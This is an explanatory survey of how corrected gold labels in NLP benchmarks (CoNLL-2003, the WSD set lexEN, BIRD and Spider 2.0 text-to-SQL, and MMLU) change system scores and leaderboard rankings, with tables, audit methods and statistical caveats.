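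They also estimated label quality using only sentences on which at least two versions disagree. In that sample, they found about 10 percent of names wrong or missing in the original and about 1 percent in CleanCoNLL. Error rates across the whole benchmark are probably lower.

Training experiments suggest that many of the differences between the original labels and CleanCoNLL's are systematic. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) trained FLERT on 5,885 sentences and tested it on CleanCoNLL's labels. FLERT scored 94.0 when trained on CleanCoNLL's labels, 89.8 when trained on the original ones, and 93.7 when trained on clean labels with random errors added at about the original labels' error rate. Random errors have little effect on what a model learns, but like the MultiWOZ trackers, it learns the annotators' consistent habits, such as labelling national teams as locations.

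### Language model papers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on language models still tend to cite the 2003 release without naming an annotation version. *ToMMeR* (2025), which detects names using a language model's internal representations, cites Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder and gives the number of articles. Readers can't tell from this which version of the labels it used, because the corrected versions cover the same articles.

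*DE-NER* (August 2026) also cites only the 2003 paper for the labels it calls "CoNLL03". It tests prompting methods without labelled examples (zero-shot). Its own method raises GPT-4o-mini's score from 75.54 with a plain prompt to 76.21, a smaller change than most of the label revisions cause in trained systems' scores. A model that has not trained on the benchmark also has to infer its labelling conventions. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 91 on persons, 72 on locations, 59 on organisations and 21 on miscellaneous names. The corrected versions disagree most about the rules for the low-scoring types, although these types may also be harder for other reasons.

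*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (January 2026) reports scores under the heading "CoNLL2003", including 89.97 for GPT-3 and 93.64 for a fine-tuned version of ACE. The ACE score is close to the 93.56 that Rücker and Akbik measured on the original labels and more than 2 points below their result on CleanCoNLL, so it was probably measured on the original labels. However, they also measured 93.48 on CoNLL-CODAIT, so the score alone can't confirm which version was used.

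The name CoNLL++ is ambiguous. In 2022, other researchers also gave it to a new set of more recent news articles, so a paper that reports a score on "CoNLL++" has to cite the dataset it used.

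## Word sense disambiguation: the same predictions scored against three sets of labels

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which of a word's dictionary meanings fits a given sentence. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) gives the example of "shot", which has different meanings in "a flu shot" and "a shot of whisky". Researchers usually take the list of possible senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English.

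The main English test set for word sense disambiguation has been corrected twice. In 2026 a team re-scored the stored outputs of 11 systems against the original labels and both corrected versions. A specialised system came first on the original labels but sixth on each corrected version, behind five language models.

### The 2017 labels and the 2022 revision

*Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) combined five test sets from competitions held between 2001 and 2015. The combined set has 7,253 items. Each item is one word in a sentence, and its label comes from WordNet. According to Navigli, the best scores on such tests rose from 65–70 percent to about 83 percent as newer neural models arrived.

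Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, had one expert linguist check 5,523 of the labels. They left out words with only one sense and the 2007 test set, which researchers mostly use for development. The linguist accepted 72.6 percent of the labels and found a wrong sense in 8.0 percent. For example, the label for "ties" in "close ties with the Iraqi Oil Ministry" was the sense meaning a drawn contest. Another 9.4 percent needed extra senses, any of which now counts as correct. For 6.8 percent, no WordNet sense fitted, and the rest had the wrong word form or part of speech. The revised test set has 4,917 items.

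Maru and colleagues scored seven systems against the old and new labels for these items. All seven scored higher on the new labels, by 1.6 to 3.6 points, and their ranking did not change. The bad labels were concentrated in the items that every system failed. Among 500 such items, the linguist accepted only 44.6 percent of the labels unchanged and found a wrong sense in 17.8 percent.

### How lexEN was made

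In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that the 2022 revision had missed. Having several experts check all 4,917 items would have been expensive, so they used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 to choose which ones to review. They ran eight variants of the model and flagged an item if at least six disagreed with its label, which produced 363 items. A threshold of five would have added 59 items, and a threshold of one would have flagged 867 in total.

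Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items without seeing each other's answers. They saw each word in context with all its WordNet senses, and either chose the best one or reported that they could not answer. The review tool highlighted the senses that the earlier annotation or the models had proposed, but did not show which source had proposed which.

If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, that sense became the label. Otherwise, the item was dropped. This rule was fixed in advance.

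| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| New label | 211 |
| Existing label confirmed | 96 |
| Removed: at least two lexicographers could not answer | 27 |
| Removed: all three chose different senses | 29 |
| Total | 363 |

In one item, verbal fireworks have dominated some talks "for the past week". The 2022 label for "week" was "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday". All three lexicographers instead chose another WordNet sense, "any period of seven consecutive days", since nothing in the sentence suggests that the week began on a Sunday. A system that chose this general sense was marked wrong under the 2022 labels but is marked right under the new ones.

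WordNet sometimes lacked a suitable sense. In one item, the writer wishes that political leaders were "mute", but the only sense available was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. None of the lexicographers accepted that sense, so the item was removed.

The resulting version, lexEN, has 4,861 items. The lexicographers reviewed only 307 of them, and the other 4,554 keep their 2022 labels.

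### A record for each label

Philippov and colleagues published the lexicographers' individual choices and comments along with the final labels, so a reader can trace any of the 211 changes back to the people who voted for it. The release includes a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Later corrections will appear as a separate version, lexEN-v2, so that old scores remain reproducible.

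SenseBench is a public leaderboard with results for 57 language models. Each model picks from a numbered list of WordNet senses, which is easier than coming up with the sense itself. SenseBench stores every prompt and raw response, and an automated check recomputes the published scores from them. Anyone can therefore re-score the old responses when the labels change.

Storing the exact prompts matters because prompts also affect scores. The 11 model configurations compared scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher with a detailed prompt than with a minimal one, a difference similar in size to many of the changes from correcting the labels.

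### Eleven systems under three sets of labels

The next table gives each system's accuracy, with its rank in brackets. The first six systems are general-purpose language models. SANDWiCH, ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM are specialised systems trained on text with labelled senses, and the last row is a baseline that always chooses a word's most frequent sense.

| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | lexEN | Change, 2022 to lexEN |
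|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 (3) | 91.8 (3) | 95.6 (1) | +3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 (2) | 91.9 (2) | 95.2 (2) | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 (4) | 92.1 (1) | 94.9 (3) | +2.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2 (5) | 88.1 (4) | 90.7 (4) | +2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8 (6=) | 87.2 (5) | 89.4 (5) | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 (10) | 81.0 (8) | 82.7 (8) | +1.7 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 (1) | 86.1 (6) | 85.2 (6) | −0.9 |
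| ConSeC | 81.8 (6=) | 84.2 (7) | 84.9 (7) | +0.7 |
| ESCHER | 77.7 (8) | 80.8 (9) | 81.4 (9) | +0.6 |
| BEM | 76.6 (9) | 79.3 (10) | 79.7 (10) | +0.4 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 (11) | 61.3 (11) | 61.6 (11) | +0.3 |

All the scores cover the same 4,861 items, so the 56 removed items have no effect on the comparison.

Most of the reordering comes from the 2022 revision. Nine of the 55 pairs of systems reverse order between the 2017 and 2022 labels, and five of those nine involve SANDWiCH. Only three pairs reverse order between the 2022 labels and lexEN, all among the top three systems.

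The final round of corrections widened the gap between the two kinds of system more than it changed their order. The language models gained 1.7 to 3.8 points, while the three older specialised systems and the baseline gained 0.3 to 0.7. With 211 changed labels, no system could have gained more than 4.3 points, and GPT-5.5 gained most of that.

ConSeC gained 113 items because the lexicographers changed the label to its answer, but lost 79 where it had matched the old label, so its net gain was small. GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5. It had made about 400 errors under the 2022 labels, so the corrections removed nearly half of them.

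SANDWiCH is the only system whose score fell in both rounds. One possible reason is that it had learned the original annotators' habits, as the MultiWOZ trackers did. It was trained on SemCor, an older collection of text with WordNet labels (*SANDWiCH*, 2025). But ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM were also trained on SemCor and their scores rose, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### The top three models are tied

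GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come in a different order under each set of labels. None of these orders means much. Philippov and colleagues compared the three models under lexEN with a paired bootstrap and McNemar's test:

| Comparison | Lead, points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | −0.14 to 0.95 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.08 to 1.28 | 0.03 |
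| Claude Fable 5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.89 | 0.38 |

GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini would be significant on its own, but not after adjusting for three comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017. GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting than Gemini offers. With both models on the "high" setting, GPT-5.5's lead falls to 0.3 points.

### Were the models right, or did the review list favour them?

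Philippov and colleagues conclude that the language models had often been right and the old labels wrong. But the lexicographers could change a label only where GPT-5.5's answer differed from it, and a one-sided audit like this tends to find the label errors that lowered the chosen model's score. If GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer as the 2022 linguist, nobody reviewed the item.

Several results support the first reading. The language models already had a large advantage on the 2022 labels, which predate lexEN. GPT-5.5's lead over ConSeC grew from 3.6 points on the 2017 labels to 7.6 on the 2022 labels and 10.7 on lexEN. More than half of that increase came from the 2022 revision, which one linguist made years before GPT-5.5 was released. However, the 2022 labels are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

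The lexicographers also rejected some of the models' objections. They confirmed the existing label on 96 of the 307 items they kept, and sometimes rejected an answer that all the leading models shared. For example, in the phrase "negotiation text", the top three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

The highlighted senses could have anchored the lexicographers' decisions, as the parsers' output did in Berzak and colleagues' experiment. The tool highlighted at least two senses when its sources disagreed, so anchoring would not necessarily have favoured the models over the old label. But it could still have drawn the lexicographers away from senses that none of the sources had proposed. Philippov and colleagues did not measure this effect, and suggest repeating part of the review without highlights.

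A separate experiment suggests that when GPT-5.5 disagrees with human labels, its label is often better. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 annotated words in SemCor, and it changed 21.3 percent of the labels. They then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, changing only the training labels. The systems gained 2.4 to 3.4 points on the full 2017 test set and 5.3 to 6.2 on the 2022 version. If the changes had mostly been quirks of GPT-5.5, training on them should have made the systems agree less with human test labels. Relabelling with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave similar results. Most of these results come from single training runs, but the gains are large and consistent.

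### What the outside models can show

To check whether models score higher on lexEN merely by agreeing with GPT-5.5, Philippov and colleagues looked at model families that had no part in the flagging. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8 points from the final corrections and Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3. Claude Fable 5 came out after the flagging was finished, so it could not have influenced which items were flagged. Its safety filter blocked 297 items, which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Leaving out the corrections to those items made almost no difference.

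This is good evidence that the new labels do not just reflect peculiarities of GPT-5.5, but it can't rule out preferences that the language models share. On the 307 reviewed items, the top three models agreed with each other much more than with the lexicographers. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.79 between models and 0.55 between models and lexicographers. If the models prefer the same senses, labels based on one of them would raise the others' scores too.

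The check also does not rule out a smaller advantage specific to GPT-5.5. It gained more than either outside model and moved from 0.3 points behind Gemini under the 2022 labels to 0.7 ahead under lexEN. The design makes such a shift likely because the lexicographers reviewed items that GPT-5.5's own variants had disputed, and GPT-5.5 had few points to lose on those. An item that Gemini got right would not have reached the lexicographers if GPT-5.5 had given the same wrong answer as the label.

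Philippov and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5 does not lead on the 307 reviewed items, where it scores 66.1 percent and Claude Fable 5 scores 68.1. But this comparison is biased against GPT-5.5. On the 96 items where the lexicographers confirmed the old label, most GPT-5.5 variants had already rejected that label, and GPT-5.5 can have got at most 13 of them right. Its lower score on the reviewed items therefore does not show that the corrections were neutral.

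The best test would be to send a random sample of unflagged items through the same review. Philippov and colleagues plan to do this but have not yet. In the meantime, they compared the 4,554 unreviewed labels with the answers of five model families outside the panel. All five gave the same alternative sense for only 16 items, and at least four did for 51. This suggests that GPT-5.5 missed few of the errors that other language models would detect. The comparison does not estimate how many errors the models share with the labels, and correcting those would lower the models' scores.

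The models were probably right on most of the 211 changed items, and the language models' lead over the older systems does not depend on lexEN. The exact size of their gain in the final round and GPT-5.5's first place are less reliable.

### How often the lexicographers agreed

The lexicographers often disagreed. All three gave the same answer on only 35.5 percent of the 363 flagged items, with a kappa of 0.537, and each pair agreed on 47 to 59 percent. These items were unusually difficult, so agreement on the whole test set would presumably be higher. But 183 of the 307 reviewed labels had only two of the three votes, and a different group might well have decided some of them differently.

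WordNet's very fine sense distinctions are one cause. Lacerra, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *CSI* that WordNet's senses are too hard to tell apart, and proposed a coarser set. In one lexEN item, a ruling mentions "no evidence" of a jury acting on passion. Two lexicographers chose the general sense of evidence as grounds for belief, and the third chose the legal sense. Both choices are reasonable, and few readers would need to distinguish the two senses.

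Philippov and colleagues therefore grouped similar senses and rescored the same answers. They tried their own grouping, Glite, and three public ones, including CSI. The table gives the lexicographers' agreement on the 363 flagged items and the top three models' average accuracy on the 307 that remained.

| Senses | Lexicographers' kappa | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, ungrouped | 0.537 | 66.3 |
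| Glite | 0.740 | 87.0 |
| CSI | 0.645 | 78.3 |
| WordNet supersenses | 0.683 | 80.7 |
| WordNet Domains | 0.575 | 81.2 |

Some improvement is inevitable, because merging senses can turn a disagreement into a match but never the reverse. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues grouped the senses at random 1,000 times, keeping Glite's group sizes. The random groupings raised kappa by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.20 for Glite, and the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22. About half of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer choices, and the rest from merging senses that people and models confuse.

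The Glite grouping gives the best result in both columns, but five of the paper's seven authors, including the lead authors, work at Glite, the company that developed it for a language-learning product and also releases lexEN and SenseBench. Another co-author, Penny Hands, was one of the three lexicographers. She could not change a label alone, but her vote could decide an item on which the other two disagreed. The paper discloses these interests. The public groupings provide a useful check because they also raise agreement and accuracy, though by less. The Glite grouping's better results may be partly deserved, since it came closest of the groupings tested to how five professional dictionaries divide the senses of 100 words.

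Grouping the senses also reduces the effect of the label corrections. Under Glite, GPT-5.5 gains 4.0 points instead of 10.2 from the 2017 labels to lexEN, so more than half of its original gain came from distinctions that the grouping removes. The ranking still changes, however. SANDWiCH comes first on the 2017 labels with 94.9 percent and falls to seventh on lexEN with 93.4, while the top three language models score between 98.6 and 98.7.

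## Text-to-SQL: expert corrections that reordered a leaderboard

A text-to-SQL system turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (January 2026), Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 items sampled from BIRD, one of the field's main benchmarks, and found that the ranking of 16 systems changed greatly. Unlike the lexicographers who revised the word-sense labels, they often changed the question as well as the answer, so they could not simply re-score the systems' old outputs.

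### Execution accuracy

*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a collection of 12,751 questions about 95 databases in fields from hockey to healthcare. Each item has a question, a gold SQL query and often a hint, such as the definition of a term. The test set is hidden, so researchers mostly work with the Dev set of 1,534 public questions or with Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of it.

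Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the system's query returns the same result as the gold query. The scorer runs both queries on the same database, turns each result into an unordered set of rows, and accepts the system's query only if the two sets are identical (*ReToolSQL*, 2026). A query can therefore be written quite differently from the gold query and still be scored as correct.

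A wrong query can also return the right result by luck. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives an example. The gold query averages a customer's order totals, while the system's query averages the prices of individual items. The results match because each of that customer's orders contains one item. While training a model, Zhu and Choi ran a program that searches for data on which the gold query and the model's query would return different results. It found such data for 32.8 percent of the queries that had been counted as correct under execution accuracy.

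### Four kinds of annotation error

Jin and colleagues sort the errors they found into four patterns:

- **The query doesn't do what the question asks.** A question in Spider 2.0, another text-to-SQL benchmark, asks about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The database function expects longitude first, but the gold query gives latitude first, so it looks up a place in eastern Europe instead of the Persian Gulf.
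- **The query misreads the database.** One BIRD question asks what percentage of cards without power are in French. The gold query counts a card once for every language it appears in, which gives 13 percent instead of 48.
- **The annotator got a fact about the subject wrong.** A question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The hint equates this with "K-12", which includes kindergarten, and the gold query uses the K-12 figure.
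- **The question is ambiguous.** One asks for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column.

Misreading the database is the most common pattern, affecting about 58 percent of the faulty items in each benchmark.

### How the AI reviewer and the experts divided the work

The audit began with SAR-Agent, a reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each item, it ran its own queries on the database to test parts of the gold query, then wrote a report. Two of the paper's four authors independently checked every item it flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then searched the same databases for more examples of the errors they had seen. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier review in which experts at the company Arcwise had found 161.

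| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Items audited | 498 | 121 |
| Flagged by SAR-Agent | 274 | 79 |
| Confirmed by the experts | 228 | 70 |
| Errors after all steps | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

The Spider figure covers only the items with public gold queries, out of 547 in that version of the benchmark.

These rates could be too low, because the experts did not check every unflagged item from scratch. Zhu and Choi used the same kind of reviewer on 2,500 items from BIRD's training set and had experts inspect each one. The reviewer caught only 24.5 percent of the errors.

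But the rates don't measure the share of answers that BIRD grades wrongly, because they include ambiguous questions and faulty hints, and because a flawed query may still return the right result. The group's corrected Mini-Dev changes 26.5 percent of the gold queries, or 16.1 percent in a version that leaves the questions and hints unchanged. *MCI-SQL* (2026), by another team, changed 412 of the 1,534 Dev items (27 percent), keeping the old query whenever the corrected one returned the same result.

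### Sixteen systems on 100 questions

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 items at random from the Dev set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions, 17 hints and one database description, and many items needed more than one change. They also added data to the databases for six items so that wrong queries would no longer pass by chance.

They then ran every system on BIRD's leaderboard that had public code and worked on their own computers, 16 in all. Most guide a language model through several steps, such as choosing tables, drafting a query and repairing it. The next table gives execution accuracy on the original items, on the items with all the corrections, and on a version where experts corrected only the gold queries.

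| System | Original | Rank | All corrections | Rank | Gold queries only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 | 69 | 13 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11= | 71 | 7= |
| CSC-SQL | 67 | 3 | 74 | 6 | 70 | 10= |
| GSR | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13= | 75 | 3= |
| Alpha-SQL | 65 | 5 | 78 | 3 | 76 | 2 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1= | 75 | 3= |
| CHESS | 62 | 7= | 81 | 1= | 80 | 1 |
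| E-SQL | 62 | 7= | 70 | 8= | 75 | 3= |
| OmniSQL | 60 | 9= | 69 | 11= | 71 | 7= |
| RSL-SQL | 60 | 9= | 76 | 4 | 71 | 7= |
| DTS-SQL | 60 | 9= | 56 | 15 | 58 | 15= |
| TA-SQL | 59 | 12= | 70 | 8= | 74 | 6 |
| DIN-SQL | 59 | 12= | 70 | 8= | 70 | 10= |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 | 70 | 10= |
| DAIL-SQL | 56 | 15= | 68 | 13= | 63 | 14 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 15= | 52 | 16 | 58 | 15= |

With all the corrections applied, twelve systems' scores rose and four fell. The relative changes ranged from a 7 percent fall for SFT CodeS-15B to a 31 percent rise for CHESS. CHESS went from 62 percent and joint seventh place to 81 percent and joint first. MAC-SQL rose nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine. The order reversed in 42 of the 120 pairs of systems.

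### What the two correlations compare

Spearman's rank correlation between the original and corrected rankings is 0.32. Both rankings use the same 100 items, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the new order.

To check whether a sample of 100 was too small to rank the systems, Jin and colleagues also compared the ranking on the uncorrected sample with the ranking on the full Dev set, and found a correlation of 0.85. The sample reproduces the leaderboard's order fairly well with the original annotations, which suggests that the corrections caused most of the reordering.

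The sample and the full set contain the same kinds of errors, so the 0.85 doesn't show that the original order was right. The 0.32 is imprecise because it comes from only 16 systems. A rough 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the two rankings could be unrelated or fairly strongly related.

### How much of the reordering could be chance?

With 100 items and an accuracy near 70 percent, the standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 9 points either way. Many systems scored much closer together than that, with ten between 56 and 62 on the original items and eight between 68 and 71 after all the corrections.

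Small differences in score can therefore produce large changes in rank. GSR fell from fourth to joint thirteenth even though its score rose by two points. Three more correct answers would have put it joint seventh.

The largest changes in score are harder to attribute to chance. CHESS went from wrong to right on 26 of the corrected items and from right to wrong on only 4. It began 11 points behind Contextual-SQL and finished 10 points ahead. Even if the two systems' changes were unrelated, this 21-point swing would be nearly three standard errors, although the pair stands out partly because it is among the most extreme of 120 pairs. The order at the top of the new leaderboard is much less certain, since CHESS ties with GenaSQL and leads Alpha-SQL by three items.

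Rerunning the systems adds some random variation. CHESS gained a net 22 correct answers on the items with corrected questions, hints or queries, but its total rose by only 19. It must have lost at least three on items without these corrections, probably because it answered differently on the second run.

### When a correction changes the question

One BIRD item asks who had the slowest time on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. Several races have that name, and the question doesn't specify whether to return the driver's name or ID number. The gold query also sorts the times as text, which would put an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one. Jin and colleagues rewrote the question to cover every year and ask for the ID, fixed the sorting, and added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap to catch queries that sort times as text.

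A system that answered the old question with a name might well answer the new one correctly, but there is no way to tell from its stored output. The corrected score therefore reflects both how systems respond to clearer questions and how the benchmark grades them.

The last two columns of the table separate these effects, because the experts wrote new gold queries for the original questions, hints and databases. The systems receive the same input as before, so this is close to a re-scoring. The correlation with the original ranking is still only about 0.39. Much of the reordering therefore doesn't depend on rewriting the questions.

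The choice of what to correct still affects where individual systems rank. GSR is joint third when only the gold queries change but joint thirteenth when the questions change too, while Contextual-SQL rises from thirteenth to seventh. The two corrected rankings correlate at just 0.59. Leaving out the added data makes little difference, with a correlation of 0.95.

### Systems that learned the annotators' mistakes

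BIRD's annotators often forgot the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same thing twice. This omission explains 5 of the 12 items that CHESS gained through corrections to the gold query alone. On two of those five, SFT CodeS-15B lost credit because it also left out DISTINCT.

Training on BIRD can teach this habit. Zhu and Choi found that a model trained on uncorrected BIRD items used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. When they trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on BIRD's original items, its accuracy on the corrected Mini-Dev fell by 5 to 7 points. Training it on a smaller corrected set instead raised its accuracy by about as much.

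The four systems that lost points with all the corrections applied fit this explanation. DTS-SQL and SFT CodeS-15B are fine-tuned models, Contextual-SQL chooses its final answer with a model trained on BIRD's training set, and OpenSearch-SQL puts training examples in its prompt. But OmniSQL was also trained on BIRD, and it gained nine points.

Alternatively, the corrections may have favoured OpenAI's models, because the AI reviewer used o3 and the team revised each item up to three times to reach agreement with it. The ten systems that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11 points on average, and the other six gained 3. But Alpha-SQL, which uses an open model without further training, gained 13. Learned mistakes therefore seem the better explanation, although the study wasn't designed to separate the two.

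*MCI-SQL* tested two systems on a larger set, its corrected version of all 1,534 Dev items. The corrections raised the score of its own prompt-based system from 72.0 to 77.7 percent, but raised that of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, a model trained partly on BIRD, only from 68.7 to 69.2. This again suggests that trained systems benefit less from correction, but the same team built the prompt-based system and corrected the benchmark, so its idea of a correct query may have influenced both.

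Zhu and Choi ran five of the leaderboard's systems on 498 corrected Mini-Dev items. Apart from a tie for last place, the order was the same whether the corrections covered only the gold queries or the questions too. Contextual-SQL beat CSC-SQL by 3 to 4 points. It had also led on the original sample of 100, but CSC-SQL led on both corrected versions of that sample. Several of the other systems ran on a newer model, GPT-5.2, so their positions can't be compared directly.

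### BIRD's corrected releases

The BIRD team began correcting the Dev set well before this audit. After a cleaning in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35 to 49.15 and ChatGPT's from 37.22 to 42.24, according to BIRD. The leaderboard still listed both old scores in July 2024, next to those of systems submitted after the cleaning. *MCI-SQL* still reported 46.35 for GPT-4 in 2026.

In November 2025, two months before Jin and colleagues published, the BIRD team released another corrected Dev set. Five PhD researchers led a review of every item, with help from engineers and master's students, and revised questions, hints and queries (BIRD, 2025). The team thanks Arcwise, among others, for suggestions. It regards some ambiguity as inherent in language, so it plans a setting in which systems can ask for clarification and does not aim to remove all ambiguity.

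The release notes give new scores for 16 language models but none for older leaderboard systems such as CHESS and Contextual-SQL, so they don't show whether the corrections changed the leaderboard's order. In March 2026, when the new release was already out, *MCI-SQL* still described BIRD's revision as unreleased and used its own corrected set instead.

Other groups have made their own corrections. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) accepted 1,193 of the Dev set's gold queries because three language models agreed on them, which left 341 to examine further. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) reported additional wrong gold queries, including one that returns cards' ID numbers when the question asks for their names. It recommends accepting several valid queries for each question.

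### Spider 2.0's updates and changing data

The Spider 2.0 team has updated both its questions and its scoring. In July 2025 it rewrote questions to remove ambiguity, including 71 of the 121 that Jin and colleagues had audited. Jin and colleagues found that the rewrite lowered the error rate among those 121 only from 66.1 to 62.8 percent and introduced new errors in six items. One new formula divides motorcyclist deaths by collisions, and the result is labeled a percentage of deaths even though it could exceed 100 percent.

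The release notes in xlang-ai's *Spider 2.0* repository mention new leaderboard scores, which BIRD's do not. In October 2025 the team fixed a problem in the scoring program and updated the scores of the affected systems. It also changed gold queries that month, after the audit, so the audit's 62.8 percent figure applies to an earlier version of the benchmark.

Some gold answers become wrong over time because many of the databases are live, while the stored answers come from a particular date. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* (2026) examined 32 items that the company's system had failed and attributed 28 of the failures to the benchmark, including 20 where the data had changed. The company audited only its own system's failures, so the audit can't show how often outdated answers help a system. The company's corrected version of the benchmark drops 23 of the 547 items, mostly because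 their data had changed or disappeared.

The top system on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard has nevertheless reached 90.31 percent. A system can score well by matching faulty gold answers, so this score doesn't show that at least 90 percent of them are correct. The lab once released all the gold answers so that researchers could test their own systems, which would have made the benchmark's quirks easier to learn.

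## MMLU and FrontierMath: corrected answer keys in exam-style tests

MMLU and FrontierMath test language models with exam questions that each have one short answer, so the gold annotations are an answer key. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. FrontierMath has several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, and the hardest can take a researcher days to solve. Corrections have raised scores on parts of both tests by 30 points or more, but there is much less evidence that they changed which models score highest.

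### MMLU-Redux, the expert review of 2024

MMLU's creators gathered its questions from free online sources with the help of students. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) created MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. The experts judged whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option.

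More than 9 percent of the 5,700 questions had an error. After adjusting for differences in subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions have errors. The errors were heavily concentrated in some subjects, affecting 57 percent of the sampled questions in Virology, 26 percent in Logical Fallacies and more than 20 percent in College Chemistry.

In Virology, at least 30 of the 100 questions had the wrong answer in the key. For one of them, the key's answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. In College Chemistry, faulty copying had sometimes turned part of the question into option A and dropped the last option. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in the test.

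To see how the errors affected scores, Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions instead of correcting their keys. In their most striking example, Llama 3.1 405B rose in Virology from 16th among all the models on HELM, a public leaderboard, to first among only ten. The next table ranks the same ten models before and after the removal. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages and the 43 sampled questions that had no error.

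| Model | Virology score on HELM | Rank | Right, of 43 sound questions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 1= | 39 | 5= |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 1= | 40 | 1= |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 3= | 39 | 5= |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 3= | 37 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview) | 58% | 5 | 40 | 1= |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 6= | 38 | 8= |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 6= | 40 | 1= |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 8 | 40 | 1= |
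| Qwen2 72B | 56% | 9 | 38 | 8= |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) | 55% | 10 | 39 | 5= |

Llama 3.1 405B therefore rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first, and only three questions separate first place from last. The table is good evidence that Virology scores were about 30 points too low, but weak evidence of how the models rank. If all 57 subjects count equally, a 30-point rise in one adds only about half a point to the overall MMLU score.

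Another reported rank change can't be due to the answer key. In Human Sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91 to 43 percent when the faulty questions were removed. Removal alone could cause this drop only if it took out about 80 of the 100 questions, including almost none that GPT-4 had failed. A more likely cause is a difference between the two runs, such as refusals or answers the scorer could not read.

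In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models matched the key on faulty questions at least as often as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the test. Another possible explanation for Professional Law is that some questions are faulty only because they don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law may well give the expected answer. This explanation fits Formal Logic less well because many of its keys are wrong.

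### Twelve models that agreed against the key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between newer models to look for errors in MMLU. Their preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), tested four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. A question counted as disputed if all twelve models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key.

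Experts had already reviewed 34 of the 69 disputed questions for MMLU-Redux and found the key wrong every time. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, judged the key wrong in 29 and left six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

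One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces.

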